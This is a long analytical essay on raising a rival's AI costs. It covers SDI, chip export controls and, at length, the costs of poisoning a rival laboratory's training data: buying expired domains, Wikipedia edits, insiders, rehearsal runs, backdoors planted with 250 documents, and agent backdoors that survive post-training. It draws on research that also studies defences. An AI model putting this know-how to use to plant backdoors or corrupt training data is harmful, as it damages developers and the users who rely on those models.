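More recently, the United States has faced the higher costs, in defending against Chinese missiles. By December 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan. A battery of THAAD, an American missile defence system, cost about $800 million and protected only a small area. Ekman considers full protection prohibitively expensive, and recommends hardened bases, redundant runways, dispersed airfields and faster repairs alongside missile defences at key bases. These measures cost much less than a complete defence, so using the price of a complete defence would overstate *k*.

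### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Nitze's criteria were for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the ballistic missile defence programme that Reagan announced on 23 March 1983. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on it over the following decade. Many people credit SDI with helping to end the Cold War by presenting the Soviet Union with a technological challenge it could not meet. In the strongest version of this claim, trying to keep up bankrupted the Soviet Union.

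This account became popular when there was little Soviet evidence to check it against. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that the literature relied almost exclusively on American sources. Most of the Soviet memoirs were ambiguous and, as Podvig (2013) complains, left plenty of room for ideological interpretation.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) draws on official Soviet documents, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. The papers, now at the Hoover Institution in California, include copies of official documents and notes that officials made at the time.

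The documents show that the Soviet leadership was seriously concerned about SDI and that its first reaction was hostile. But the military, the defence industry and the political leaders never shared a single view of the programme. Podvig concludes that SDI affected Soviet policies and seriously complicated arms control, but did not hasten the end of the Cold War. Soviet planners mainly looked for ways around a shield, such as missiles better able to penetrate it and anti-satellite weapons, rather than trying to match the whole American programme. In his 2015 article, Ekman expects this kind of countermeasure to be cheaper than competing directly.

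Ekman's 2014 paper is less consistent about SDI. He suggests that the programme led Gorbachev to admit that Moscow could not afford to keep up the arms race. But he also cites it as an example of acquiescence, in which a country leaves a rival's new capability uncontested and saves the money. SDI may well have helped persuade Gorbachev that the competition was hopeless, which would count as a success for the strategy, but if the Soviets acquiesced, they did not go bankrupt paying for a response.

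Podvig's evidence is also limited, because one official's papers are a better guide to the arguments inside the government than to its total spending. Still, the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union requires that SDI caused a large rise in Soviet spending, and Podvig's findings make such a rise harder to believe.

It is also doubtful how far American officials planned these results. The Reagan administration set up a Competitive Strategies Office to devise initiatives that would run for 15 to 20 years. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last defence secretary, wrote in January 1989 that competitive strategies were not meant to bankrupt the Soviet Union. Ekman cites a review by David Andre which found that the defence secretary never made a decision directly related to the long-term competition. Even Daniel Goure, who praised the effort, conceded that SDI had no explicit connection with it. Ekman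 also reports a more favourable view from John Battilega, who thought the programme was "probably effective" for as long as the Soviet Union lasted.

### Export controls on AI chips

The largest current attempt to raise a rival's AI costs is the United States' export controls on China. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The main purpose was to deny China the hardware, but in practice the controls also raise costs. Chinese developers can still use weaker, domestic or smuggled chips, or rent data centres abroad, but they usually pay more for the same amount of useful work.

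Most of the American cost falls on companies. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a weaker model called the H20 for the Chinese market. When the US government extended its licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply commitments that it no longer expected to use. It also lost future sales, some of which would have paid for research.

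The cost to China is much harder to establish. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules. DeepSeek estimated the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. That figure shows that a developer could do a lot with restricted chips, but not what V3 would have cost with better ones. The shortage presumably gave DeepSeek's engineers a stronger reason to economise, and the methods they developed would still be useful if the controls disappeared.

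Beijing has also spent heavily on a domestic chip industry. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan of capital. Some of that money may be a response to the controls, but China had created the first such fund in 2014, eight years before they began. China was already inclined to spend on chips, as the Soviet Union was on air defence, so the total is weak evidence of how much of the spending the United States caused.

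American export policy has changed direction several times. In the summer of 2025, Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, and that December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Chinese authorities discouraged their own companies from buying the H20. These changes make it harder for either side to plan and for anyone to attribute results to the controls.

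According to Rhodium Group, China was still investing far less in AI than the United States late in 2026. The controls may explain part of that gap, but so may the shortage of capital that DeepSeek's founder described. Without a good estimate of what China would have built with free access to chips, nobody can give a reliable *k* for the controls. One advantage they have over an attack that spoils a single training run is that they can make every further unit of a rival's effort more expensive for as long as they last.

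### Ekman's conditions for success

Ekman recommends cost imposition only in areas where the initiator already has an advantage and the rival sees itself as competing. Otherwise the initiator pays for its own programme without provoking a costly reaction. He notes that China had not built a significant force against American submarines, despite the large American advantage undersea and the damage those submarines could do in a war.

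Ekman also warns against using the strategy when relations are precarious. A sudden disadvantage might lead the rival to fight, and he thinks this danger is greatest when an arms race has just begun. Allies can also suffer, because they have to bear part of the cost or because the rival puts pressure on them. Since results may take 15 to 20 years, he would start only programmes likely to keep political support and funding for that long. The chip controls changed direction several times in their first four years, so they don't obviously meet this condition.

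Ekman thinks the strategy works better if the rival has a fixed budget. The economist Thomas Schelling had objected that military budgets are not fixed, so a government that faces a new expense can take money from the civilian economy instead of cutting its other weapons. Ekman answers that an arms control agreement could set a limit, for example by fixing the ratio of American to Chinese military spending. Every dollar spent on one weakness would then have to come from elsewhere in the armed forces. Large AI companies have no such limit, since they can often raise more money from investors.

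A rival may also respond with a technological breakthrough that leaves the initiator worse off. The obvious danger of the chip controls is that China develops a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers. Contaminating a rival's data carries a similar but smaller risk. A laboratory that improves its screening after an attack may also remove ordinary errors it used to miss, and end up with a better model than if it had not been attacked.

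Above all, the initiator has to predict the rival's response correctly, and Schelling explained why this is difficult. Suppose a rival buys 10 units of some capability for $10 million each, and an opponent's action raises the price to $12 million. If the rival insists on having all 10, its spending rises from $100 million to $120 million. If it settles for 8, it spends $96 million, slightly less than before, but has less capability. If it abandons the capability, it can spend the whole $100 million elsewhere. Fairly small differences in how much the rival wants the capability can thus produce very different results.

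The Competitive Strategies Office tried to deal with this by preparing for several possible Soviet reactions to each American move. Its analysts then watched Soviet behaviour, knowing that a response might take years to appear. Someone who contaminates a rival's training data would have much less to observe. The rival laboratory can discard the bad material, train on it without noticing, or pay for new filters, all without outsiders being able to tell which it has done.

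## What it costs to make contaminated data and get it into a training set

Outsiders can estimate part of what it costs to contaminate a rival laboratory's data, though they can seldom see how the rival responds. The attacker has to pay for content (the false or corrupt material itself), placement (getting it to where the rival will train on it), preparation (learning what the rival uses and testing what works) and secrecy (hiding who was responsible). Published prices cover content, one kind of placement and small trial runs. Governments and companies don't publish what they pay for insiders or secrecy, which may well be the largest costs.

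### The price of text

An attacker can use a language model to write the false text. Suppose a rival trains on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and the attacker pays a model provider $1 per million tokens of output. Supplying 0.001% of that corpus would take 150 million tokens, or roughly 110 million words, and cost $150.

| Share of a 15-trillion-token corpus | Tokens needed | At $0.09 per million | At $1 per million | At $30 per million |
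|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 150 million | $13.50 | $150 | $4,500 |
| 0.1% | 15 billion | $1,350 | $15,000 | $450,000 |
| 1% | 150 billion | $13,500 | $150,000 | $4.5 million |

One dollar per million output tokens is a fair price for a small model in 2026. Google charges $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $2.50 for the newer 3.5 Flash-Lite, and halves both prices for work that can wait. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs 4 yuan (about 60 cents) at quiet times and twice that at busy times, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). The table's lowest price is for overnight processing and comes from *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731* by Doubleword, a company that runs other developers' models. The highest is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and comes from a comparison that the programmer Simon Willison published in April 2026.

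These prices can rise as well as fall. DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash from $0.28 per million output tokens, as listed in an earlier edition of its *Models & Pricing*, to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak hours. Google plans to double the price of its larger Gemini 3.8 Flash, from $3.75 to $7.50, in January 2027. Such changes hardly matter for a small attack. The 250 or so documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Anthropic and its partners would cost 50 cents to generate at $1 per million tokens, even if each were 2,000 tokens long.

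But the list price understates the cost of finished text, because many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Google bills that reasoning as output. A model that writes three tokens of reasoning for every token of finished text makes the text four times as expensive. Some of the attacker's text will also be wasted. If crawlers miss most of the planted pages and filters remove most of the rest, perhaps only one document in a hundred will reach the training set, and the attacker must produce a hundred times as much. Contaminating 0.001% of the corpus then costs $15,000 at the $1 price, and 1% costs $15 million.

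So text is very cheap for some attacks but not for others. A backdoor or a planted false claim may need little of it. Researchers have made models more likely to repeat medical misinformation by contaminating as little as 0.001% of the training data. Making a rival's model worse at everything presumably takes far more text, which could cost millions of dollars, particularly if it has to be good enough to pass the rival's filters.

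### What $60 bought in 2023

For a long time, researchers paid little attention to how an attacker would get contaminated data into a training set. Hundreds of papers assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied what damage this would do or how to prevent it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker with little money and no inside access could get material into a popular dataset.

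An image collection such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, is too large and legally too awkward for its makers to distribute as files. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. By then, some of the domain names in the list have expired and are for sale. Anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it, but not the captions.

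The researchers found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar collection. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at roughly a seventh of a cent each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.10% of COYO-700M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older set of about 100,000 photographs of faces. The researchers counted the domain names with the most images per dollar first, so each further purchase would have added fewer images for the same money. Expired domain names accounted for only 0.71% of LAION-400M, and not all of them were for sale, so even an attacker with unlimited money could not have controlled 1% of the collection this way.

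Older datasets were more vulnerable, but new ones were also at risk. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

A purchase would have affected only people who downloaded the images afterwards. To find out how many there were, the researchers bought six expired names from each of ten collections and recorded the requests they received. Their server returned an error message instead of an image, so they contaminated nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have contaminated, and LAION-400M was downloaded at least ten times a month. An attacker could reach many downloaders for $60, but couldn't choose whether they were rivals, students or allies. A rival that already had a copy would be unaffected.

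The study also covered Wikipedia, where an attacker doesn't need to buy anything because anyone can edit an article. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live pages, and instead gives them periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is present when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy. The researchers estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English copy. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they thought such large shares were unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive editors.

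Even 6.5% of Wikipedia is a small part of a language model's training data. English Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, so altering 6.5% of its articles would have contaminated about 0.1% of the Pile. Developers now use much larger collections, and Wikipedia's share of them is presumably smaller, although developers may train on it more than once because of its quality.

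The $60 is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a language model. It was the price of getting data into an image collection with a published list of all its sources. Text for language models comes largely from stored copies of the web, such as those made by the non-profit Common Crawl. Buying an expired domain name does not change existing copies, although it may affect later ones. The $60 also excludes the cost of making false images and the working time of the nine people who wrote the paper. An attacker who followed the paper would need less time, but would still have to pay somebody to do the work.

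### What the owners of the datasets changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections what they had found and suggested publishing a hash for each image, which is a short code calculated from the original file. A user who downloads the image later recalculates the code and discards the file if the two don't match. Six collections, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the program that most people use to download such collections. With the check turned on, an attacker gains nothing by buying an expired domain name, because users discard any image the attacker has changed.

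Only some collections adopted this remedy, and three released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has saved at a different size. In one collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who insisted on a match would have blocked the attack but lost 62% of the images still available, which the attacker might also have welcomed.

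For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding each copy back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. The researchers estimated that holding copies back for a day would let volunteers reverse 90% of bad edits first, compared with half for a five-minute delay. The researchers had no comparable remedy for the general web, because web pages have no trusted original to be compared with and nobody reviews every change to them.

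The 2023 prices are therefore historical. A well-known weakness can be cheap to exploit until the data's maintainers fix it, and then the attacker has to find another. The average cost of a long campaign would include those searches, which the price of a single purchase leaves out.

### Paying for access to one particular rival

An attacker who publishes contaminated data on the open web can't know how much of it any one rival will use. An insider can put it directly into the right dataset, which Conti, writing in Articles of War, considers the surest but riskiest route. He suggests looking for access at foreign laboratories, universities, military contractors and stores of training data.

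He sees an opportunity in the movement of AI researchers between China and the United States. He cites a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that more than 90% of the Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay after graduating. But those who stay are not working in Chinese laboratories, so the figure suggests that an American agency would find relatively few American-trained recruits there. It seems more relevant to a Chinese agency looking for people inside American companies.

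Conti doesn't say what an insider would cost, but an invented example illustrates the scale. Suppose four intelligence officers, each costing $250,000 a year, spend two years recruiting and managing an engineer, who receives $500,000. The total is $2.5 million, and the $150 for the text is negligible. If the attacker is China and its effort is a fifth of America's, the cost-exchange ratio must be at least 5 under the simple contest model, so the operation would have to cost its American rival more than $12.5 million in useful work to be worthwhile. An American operation at the same price would be worthwhile if it cost a Chinese rival more than $500,000.

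Recruitment can also fail. If only one attempt in four gives the attacker access to the right data, and each attempt costs $2.5 million, the expected cost of one success is $10 million. Even an engineer who gets access may move to another project before the laboratory trains the model. An attack through the open web can fail too, but the attacker loses less money when it does.

Attackers could also work through data suppliers, an intermediate option between planting data on the open web and using an insider at the laboratory. Developers buy examples, ratings and corrections from outside firms, which often employ many people to produce them. Hershkovitz lists insiders and these labelling operations as plausible ways in. Someone working for a supplier might be easier to recruit than an engineer at the laboratory, but would probably see only part of the data and might not know which model it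 was for. Setting up a supplier would be a larger undertaking. The firm would have to win a contract and deliver mostly good work to keep it, so the attacker would be paying to produce useful data for its rival. The rival's fees would cover some of that expense, but the good data would also offset some of the harm from the contaminated data.

Researchers have studied the feasibility of these routes much less than that of planting material on the web. The routes are hard to test because a realistic experiment would mean deceiving a working company. The lack of published prices is therefore weak evidence about whether such operations would be cheap or expensive.

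### Knowing the rival's data, and rehearsing the attack

With an image collection like LAION-400M, the attacker could read the list of sources for free. A commercial laboratory that keeps its sources private is a harder target. The attacker can guess that the laboratory uses common public material, but it may have removed the relevant pages, given them little weight, or replaced them with licensed text. To allow for this, the attacker can plant material in many more places, which raises the cost of content and placement, or pay for intelligence about the laboratory, which raises the cost of preparation.

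Trial runs can show which contaminated examples are likely to work. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors planted during fine-tuning. In each trial, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of clean and contaminated examples and measured how often the planted behaviour appeared. A small trial took about three minutes on one Nvidia H200 AI chip, and a larger one about 40 minutes. Choosing the examples for one small benchmark took about 76 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), equivalent to some 1,500 small trials. The researchers estimate that this much computing costs $75–150.

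With the same number of contaminated examples, the planted behaviour appeared in 3% to 80% of tests, depending on which examples the researchers used. On their three small benchmarks, randomly chosen sets had an average success rate of 24%, compared with 77% for sets selected through trials. An attacker can evidently gain more by spending money on testing than by spending the same amount on additional text.

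Developing the selection technique cost much more than using it once. The study's experiments took 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and exploratory work roughly doubled the total. At the same price per hour, that is $10,000 to $32,000, excluding the researchers' pay. Anyone who uses the published technique avoids most of this expense. *SilentCall* (2026) examined backdoors in freely downloadable models that can operate other software. Its 161 trial runs, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, used at most about 270 GPU-hours on the older A100 chip, or about $540 at $2 an hour.

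But a rehearsal is only useful if it resembles the rival's actual training run. Muhamed and colleagues tested the examples they had selected for one model on nine others. In two of their three settings, these examples did better than the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models. In the third, they did so on only four. When the researchers doubled the amount of clean data without adding contaminated examples, the attack's success rate fell to zero under one training procedure, but some runs still reached 71% under another. An attacker who doesn't know the rival's model, dataset size or training procedure can't be sure which of these results to expect.

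The researchers did not test attacks on pretraining, where realistic trials would be far more expensive. One full-scale trial on a model like DeepSeek's V3 would cost about as much as its $5.6 million final training run, and 1,500 trials would cost $8.4 billion. An attacker would have to use much smaller models and hope that the results carried over. Some developers release their models, which makes substitutes easier to find, but an attack on pretraining has to affect the next model, and the attacker can only run trials on earlier ones.

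### Secrecy, and the size of the whole bill

The cheapest methods tend to leave records, so an attacker who needs secrecy may have to pay more. Registries record changes in the ownership of domain names, and Wikipedia keeps a public history of edits. Carlini and colleagues used ownership records to look for earlier attacks on two image collections, checking for domain names that had changed hands and images that had changed since. They found no sign of an attack, and the closest match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. A company that sells access to a language model may also keep records of what customers ask it to write, so an attacker who bought text from the rival it was targeting could give that rival evidence of the attack.

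Conti thinks an attack through an insider would be nearly impossible to attribute. That may be true of the data, but the insider and the people who recruited and paid them would know about the operation. Under the American law he proposes to use, the president has to formally approve a covert action and Congress has to be notified, so even a very small operation would take up lawyers' and senior officials' time. A company would have no such legal authority, and exposure could cost it far more than the attack did.

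Secrecy also conflicts with the attacker's need to protect its own models. The attacker has to record what it planted and give its engineers a way to recognise it, so that they can keep it out of their own training data. The same information would help the rival remove the material and prove who planted it. The list becomes harder to keep secret as more of the attacker's teams need it.

The published prices come from three different attacks. The $150 for text comes from an attack on a language model's pretraining text, the $60 for placement from one on a public image collection, and the $75–150 for trials from one on a small fine-tuning test. Together they come to less than $400, but none of the studies demonstrated a complete attack on a rival laboratory for that amount. The total also leaves out staff, secrecy and any effort to learn what the rival uses.

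The total cost depends mainly on how specific the attacker's target is. An attacker willing to damage any model trained on a public dataset may spend only a few hundred dollars on purchases and computing. Targeting a particular laboratory at a particular stage of training requires access and information that could cost millions. Once the attacker has paid for these, further attempts through the same route may cost little until the laboratory closes it, because adding more text costs very little.

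## How much contaminated data is needed and what it does to a model

The cost of an attack depends on how many contaminated documents it needs, which depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. A few hundred documents can plant a simple hidden behaviour in a small model. Researchers have done much less work on making a model worse at everything, which is the effect that matters most to an economic competitor.

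### The 250-document experiments

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, and also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 contaminated documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

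The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish when a chosen phrase appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. Success meant that the output's perplexity, which is high when text is close to random, rose by more than 50 after the phrase. With 250 contaminated documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack did not succeed at any size.

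In a second set of experiments, the researchers taught a partly trained public model, Pythia (6.9 billion parameters), to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the contaminated share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of contaminated examples mattered much more than the share. It made little difference whether these examples appeared early, halfway through or near the end of training. Putting many of them in the same batch (the group of examples processed before each adjustment to the model) made them less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

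The figure of 250 may not hold for every model or attack. The researchers chose gibberish output partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The largest dataset in the study was less than a fiftieth the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3.

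### Why a count differs from a percentage

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. On that assumption, a developer becomes safer by collecting more text, because the attacker has to produce more too. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, collecting more text doesn't protect the developer.

The contaminated documents in the main experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of a dataset that is, and how many documents an attacker would need if an attack required the same share that worked on the 600-million-parameter model.

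| Size of training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.000003% | about 310,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since nobody has published such an experiment on 15 trillion tokens. Even 310,000 documents would cost only about $500 to generate at $1 per million tokens, so needing only a fixed number of documents saves the attacker little on text, but it helps much more with getting them into the training data.

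*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on a web page would end up in a training set. The researchers simulated comments on stored pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on real websites. About 3.4% of the pages carried comments, 72% of the simulated comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one openly published pipeline. The chance of success is therefore about 0.13% per page. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, and about 240 million to get 310,000. Automated software could feasibly target 190,000 pages, but 240 million would require a very large campaign that somebody would probably notice.

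This estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. Many sites have defences against automated posting that a stored copy of the page doesn't show, and the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, far less than the documents in the 250-document experiments. Anthropic says attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data, since someone who could guarantee that a laboratory would train on a particular page could make that page longer. Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the contaminated material first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

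The count probably stays fixed partly because the researchers chose a trigger phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text. Additional clean documents therefore contain almost nothing that would teach the model a different response to it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution. If this explanation is right, the count should rise when the training data also includes clean text on the same subject as the attacker's material.

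Adding clean data during fine-tuning had mixed effects in the trials by Muhamed and colleagues, and in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) it sometimes strengthened the attack. That study used contaminated training examples to try to give models a persona. One model, Qwen3-8B, displayed the persona in 39% to 61% of tests on average when 2% to 15% of the examples were contaminated, but in fewer than 5% when the share was 60% or more. The attack worked at low shares only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the contaminated ones. When the researchers used general instructions as the clean data, the persona almost never appeared. Developers therefore can't rely on clean data to dilute an attack, and attackers can't predict the result from the number of contaminated documents alone.

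### Two thousand false articles about vaccines

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of a planted falsehood. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile, a public text collection, with false articles about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for $5. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on clean data.

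That is a striking result for $5, though the effect is modest and the result covers only one subject. The contaminated models did as well as clean ones on the public tests that developers commonly use to evaluate medical models. A developer who relies on such tests would therefore not find the problem, and so would not spend anything on repairing it. But the test results also show that the models had lost little of their general medical ability, so a competitor hoping to make them useless for medicine would have failed.

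Some subjects are probably easier targets than others. The study's supplement lists how often medical terms occur in the Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of particular drugs are among the rarest. A false claim about a rarely mentioned drug would compete with fewer accurate passages, but fewer people would ask about that drug.

Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that doesn't require changing the training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. A program extracts the medical claims from a model's answer and flags any that the graph doesn't support. This method could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content.

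The operator doesn't have to find the false articles or retrain the model, so the screen should be much cheaper than a full repair. But the screen has to check every answer for as long as the model is in use, and some of its warnings will be wrong. It also needs a field whose facts are well organised and fairly settled. Medicine has large databases of such facts, but a developer worried about slanted political history or subtly bad code would have much less to check against.

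*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an equally narrow fault, produced by editing the model directly. Researchers changed 1.1% of a model's parameters, which made it repeat incorrect biomedical facts while it performed as before on other biomedical tasks. This method requires access to the model itself, so the result doesn't show the cost of contaminating data, but it suggests that a model can hold quite specific errors without losing much of its other knowledge.

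### Whether later training removes it

These experiments would matter less if post-training removed whatever an attacker had planted during pretraining. The evidence on this is mixed.

More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Nearly all the backdoors had worked perfectly at the start, but they faded at different speeds, which varied with how densely and how often the contaminated examples had appeared. With only three cases to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about the cause. In an appendix, they report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. They used fairly small models and one simple form of post-training, and they don't claim to have settled the question.

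Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) contaminated 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived post-training, but backdoors that made them comply with dangerous requests mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived safety training, particularly in the larger models. However, they had inserted the backdoors through fine-tuning, which an outsider posting text on the web could not do.

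The strongest evidence that planted behaviour survives post-training comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them contaminated. They then gave each model a full course of clean post-training and turned it into an agent, a system that can run commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

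| Model size | Trigger that can occur naturally in a request | Rare trigger that somebody has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the success rates after all the post-training, using the more effective of two kinds of contaminated document. The rates are less alarming than they look because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it ran the command even once. They defend this measure by arguing that a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command.

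The success rate depended heavily on the amount of contaminated data. At 0.1%, the researchers used roughly half a million contaminated documents. When they reran the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger and less contaminated data, the success rate fell from 20% with the full amount to 0.8% with a tenth of it and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. They attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance, since they trained only one model with each amount. The 2,500 documents contained about as much text as the 250 longer ones that Souly and colleagues used to reliably make models produce gibberish, but they had much less effect here, where the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training.

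Graf and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result with a planted opinion. They taught models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company to its competitor, such as Boeing to Airbus, and measured how often each model rated a sentence favouring the chosen company as more likely. In the largest model, contaminating 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised the figure from 52.5% to 71.5%, and only 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. After clean instruction training, the 0.1% model scored 54%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never seen the contaminated text. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so this last difference could easily be chance.

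Larger models kept more of the planted behaviour in the study by Hu and colleagues, but less of it in this study, where at the 0.1% dose the smallest model retained about 40% of the original shift and the two largest retained less than 15%. The results may differ because instruction training, which consists mostly of ordinary questions and answers, overwrites an opinion that affects ordinary answers but not a reaction to a trigger that the training never contains. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the two also used different behaviours, post-training and measures of success.

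Tests on larger models might settle the question, but these newer experiments instead used more realistic training and studied more varied behaviour. None of their models was as large as the 13-billion-parameter one from 2025. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the largest commercial models, but say they could not afford to test this.

### Making the whole model worse

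All of these attacks leave the model's other abilities more or less intact. Souly and colleagues ran a contaminated Pythia model and the original through seven standard tests, including school-level science questions and common-sense reasoning. The contaminated model scored at most one percentage point lower on any test, and slightly higher on some. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the contaminated 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

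The researchers wanted a backdoor that didn't visibly damage the model, because damage would make it easy to notice. Their results therefore don't rule out contamination causing general damage. But the cost of 250 documents is not a valid estimate of the cost of making a rival's model worse.

An attacker might try to turn a narrow fault into a general one by choosing a very common word as the trigger. A small number of contaminated documents would then probably no longer be enough, since millions of clean documents would contain the same word and train the model to continue normally. To lower the model's general quality, the attacker has to outweigh the effect of all the clean text in the dataset, whereas almost none of that text counteracts a backdoor with an obscure trigger.

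Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, directly tested how contaminated data affects a model's general performance. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on datasets with varying shares of contaminated text, in which the answers were either random characters or French translations of English documents. For each model, they trained a clean one of the same size for the same length of time. They then compared the two models' perplexity on ordinary clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts what comes next, so a higher figure means a worse model.

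The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where ε is the contaminated share of the training tokens, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent *a* largely determines whether a small attack is worth making. Suppose that contaminating 1% of the data raises perplexity by 1%, and the attacker can afford only a thousandth as much material.

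| Value of *a* | Increase in perplexity at 0.001% contamination |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.000001% |

Halder and colleagues prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the exponent *a* should equal 2. When training has found the best settings for the clean data, the error is at the bottom of a smooth valley. A small amount of contamination, ε, moves the settings a distance proportional to ε, and the error near the bottom rises with the square of that distance. Doubling the contamination would then quadruple the damage, while small amounts would do almost no harm.

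The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so some of those assumptions must fail in practice. They propose that this happens because rare examples are important. Limiting the influence of any unusual example can protect a learner, but a strict limit also discards useful information, and a loose one admits more contamination. Balancing these two errors can produce a fractional exponent. In a simplified statistical model, they obtain *a* = *q*/(*q* + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the number of parameters, and *a* = 2 − 2/*q* when data is plentiful relative to parameters. Here *q* describes how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme. If *q* is 3, the two values are 0.6 and about 1.33.

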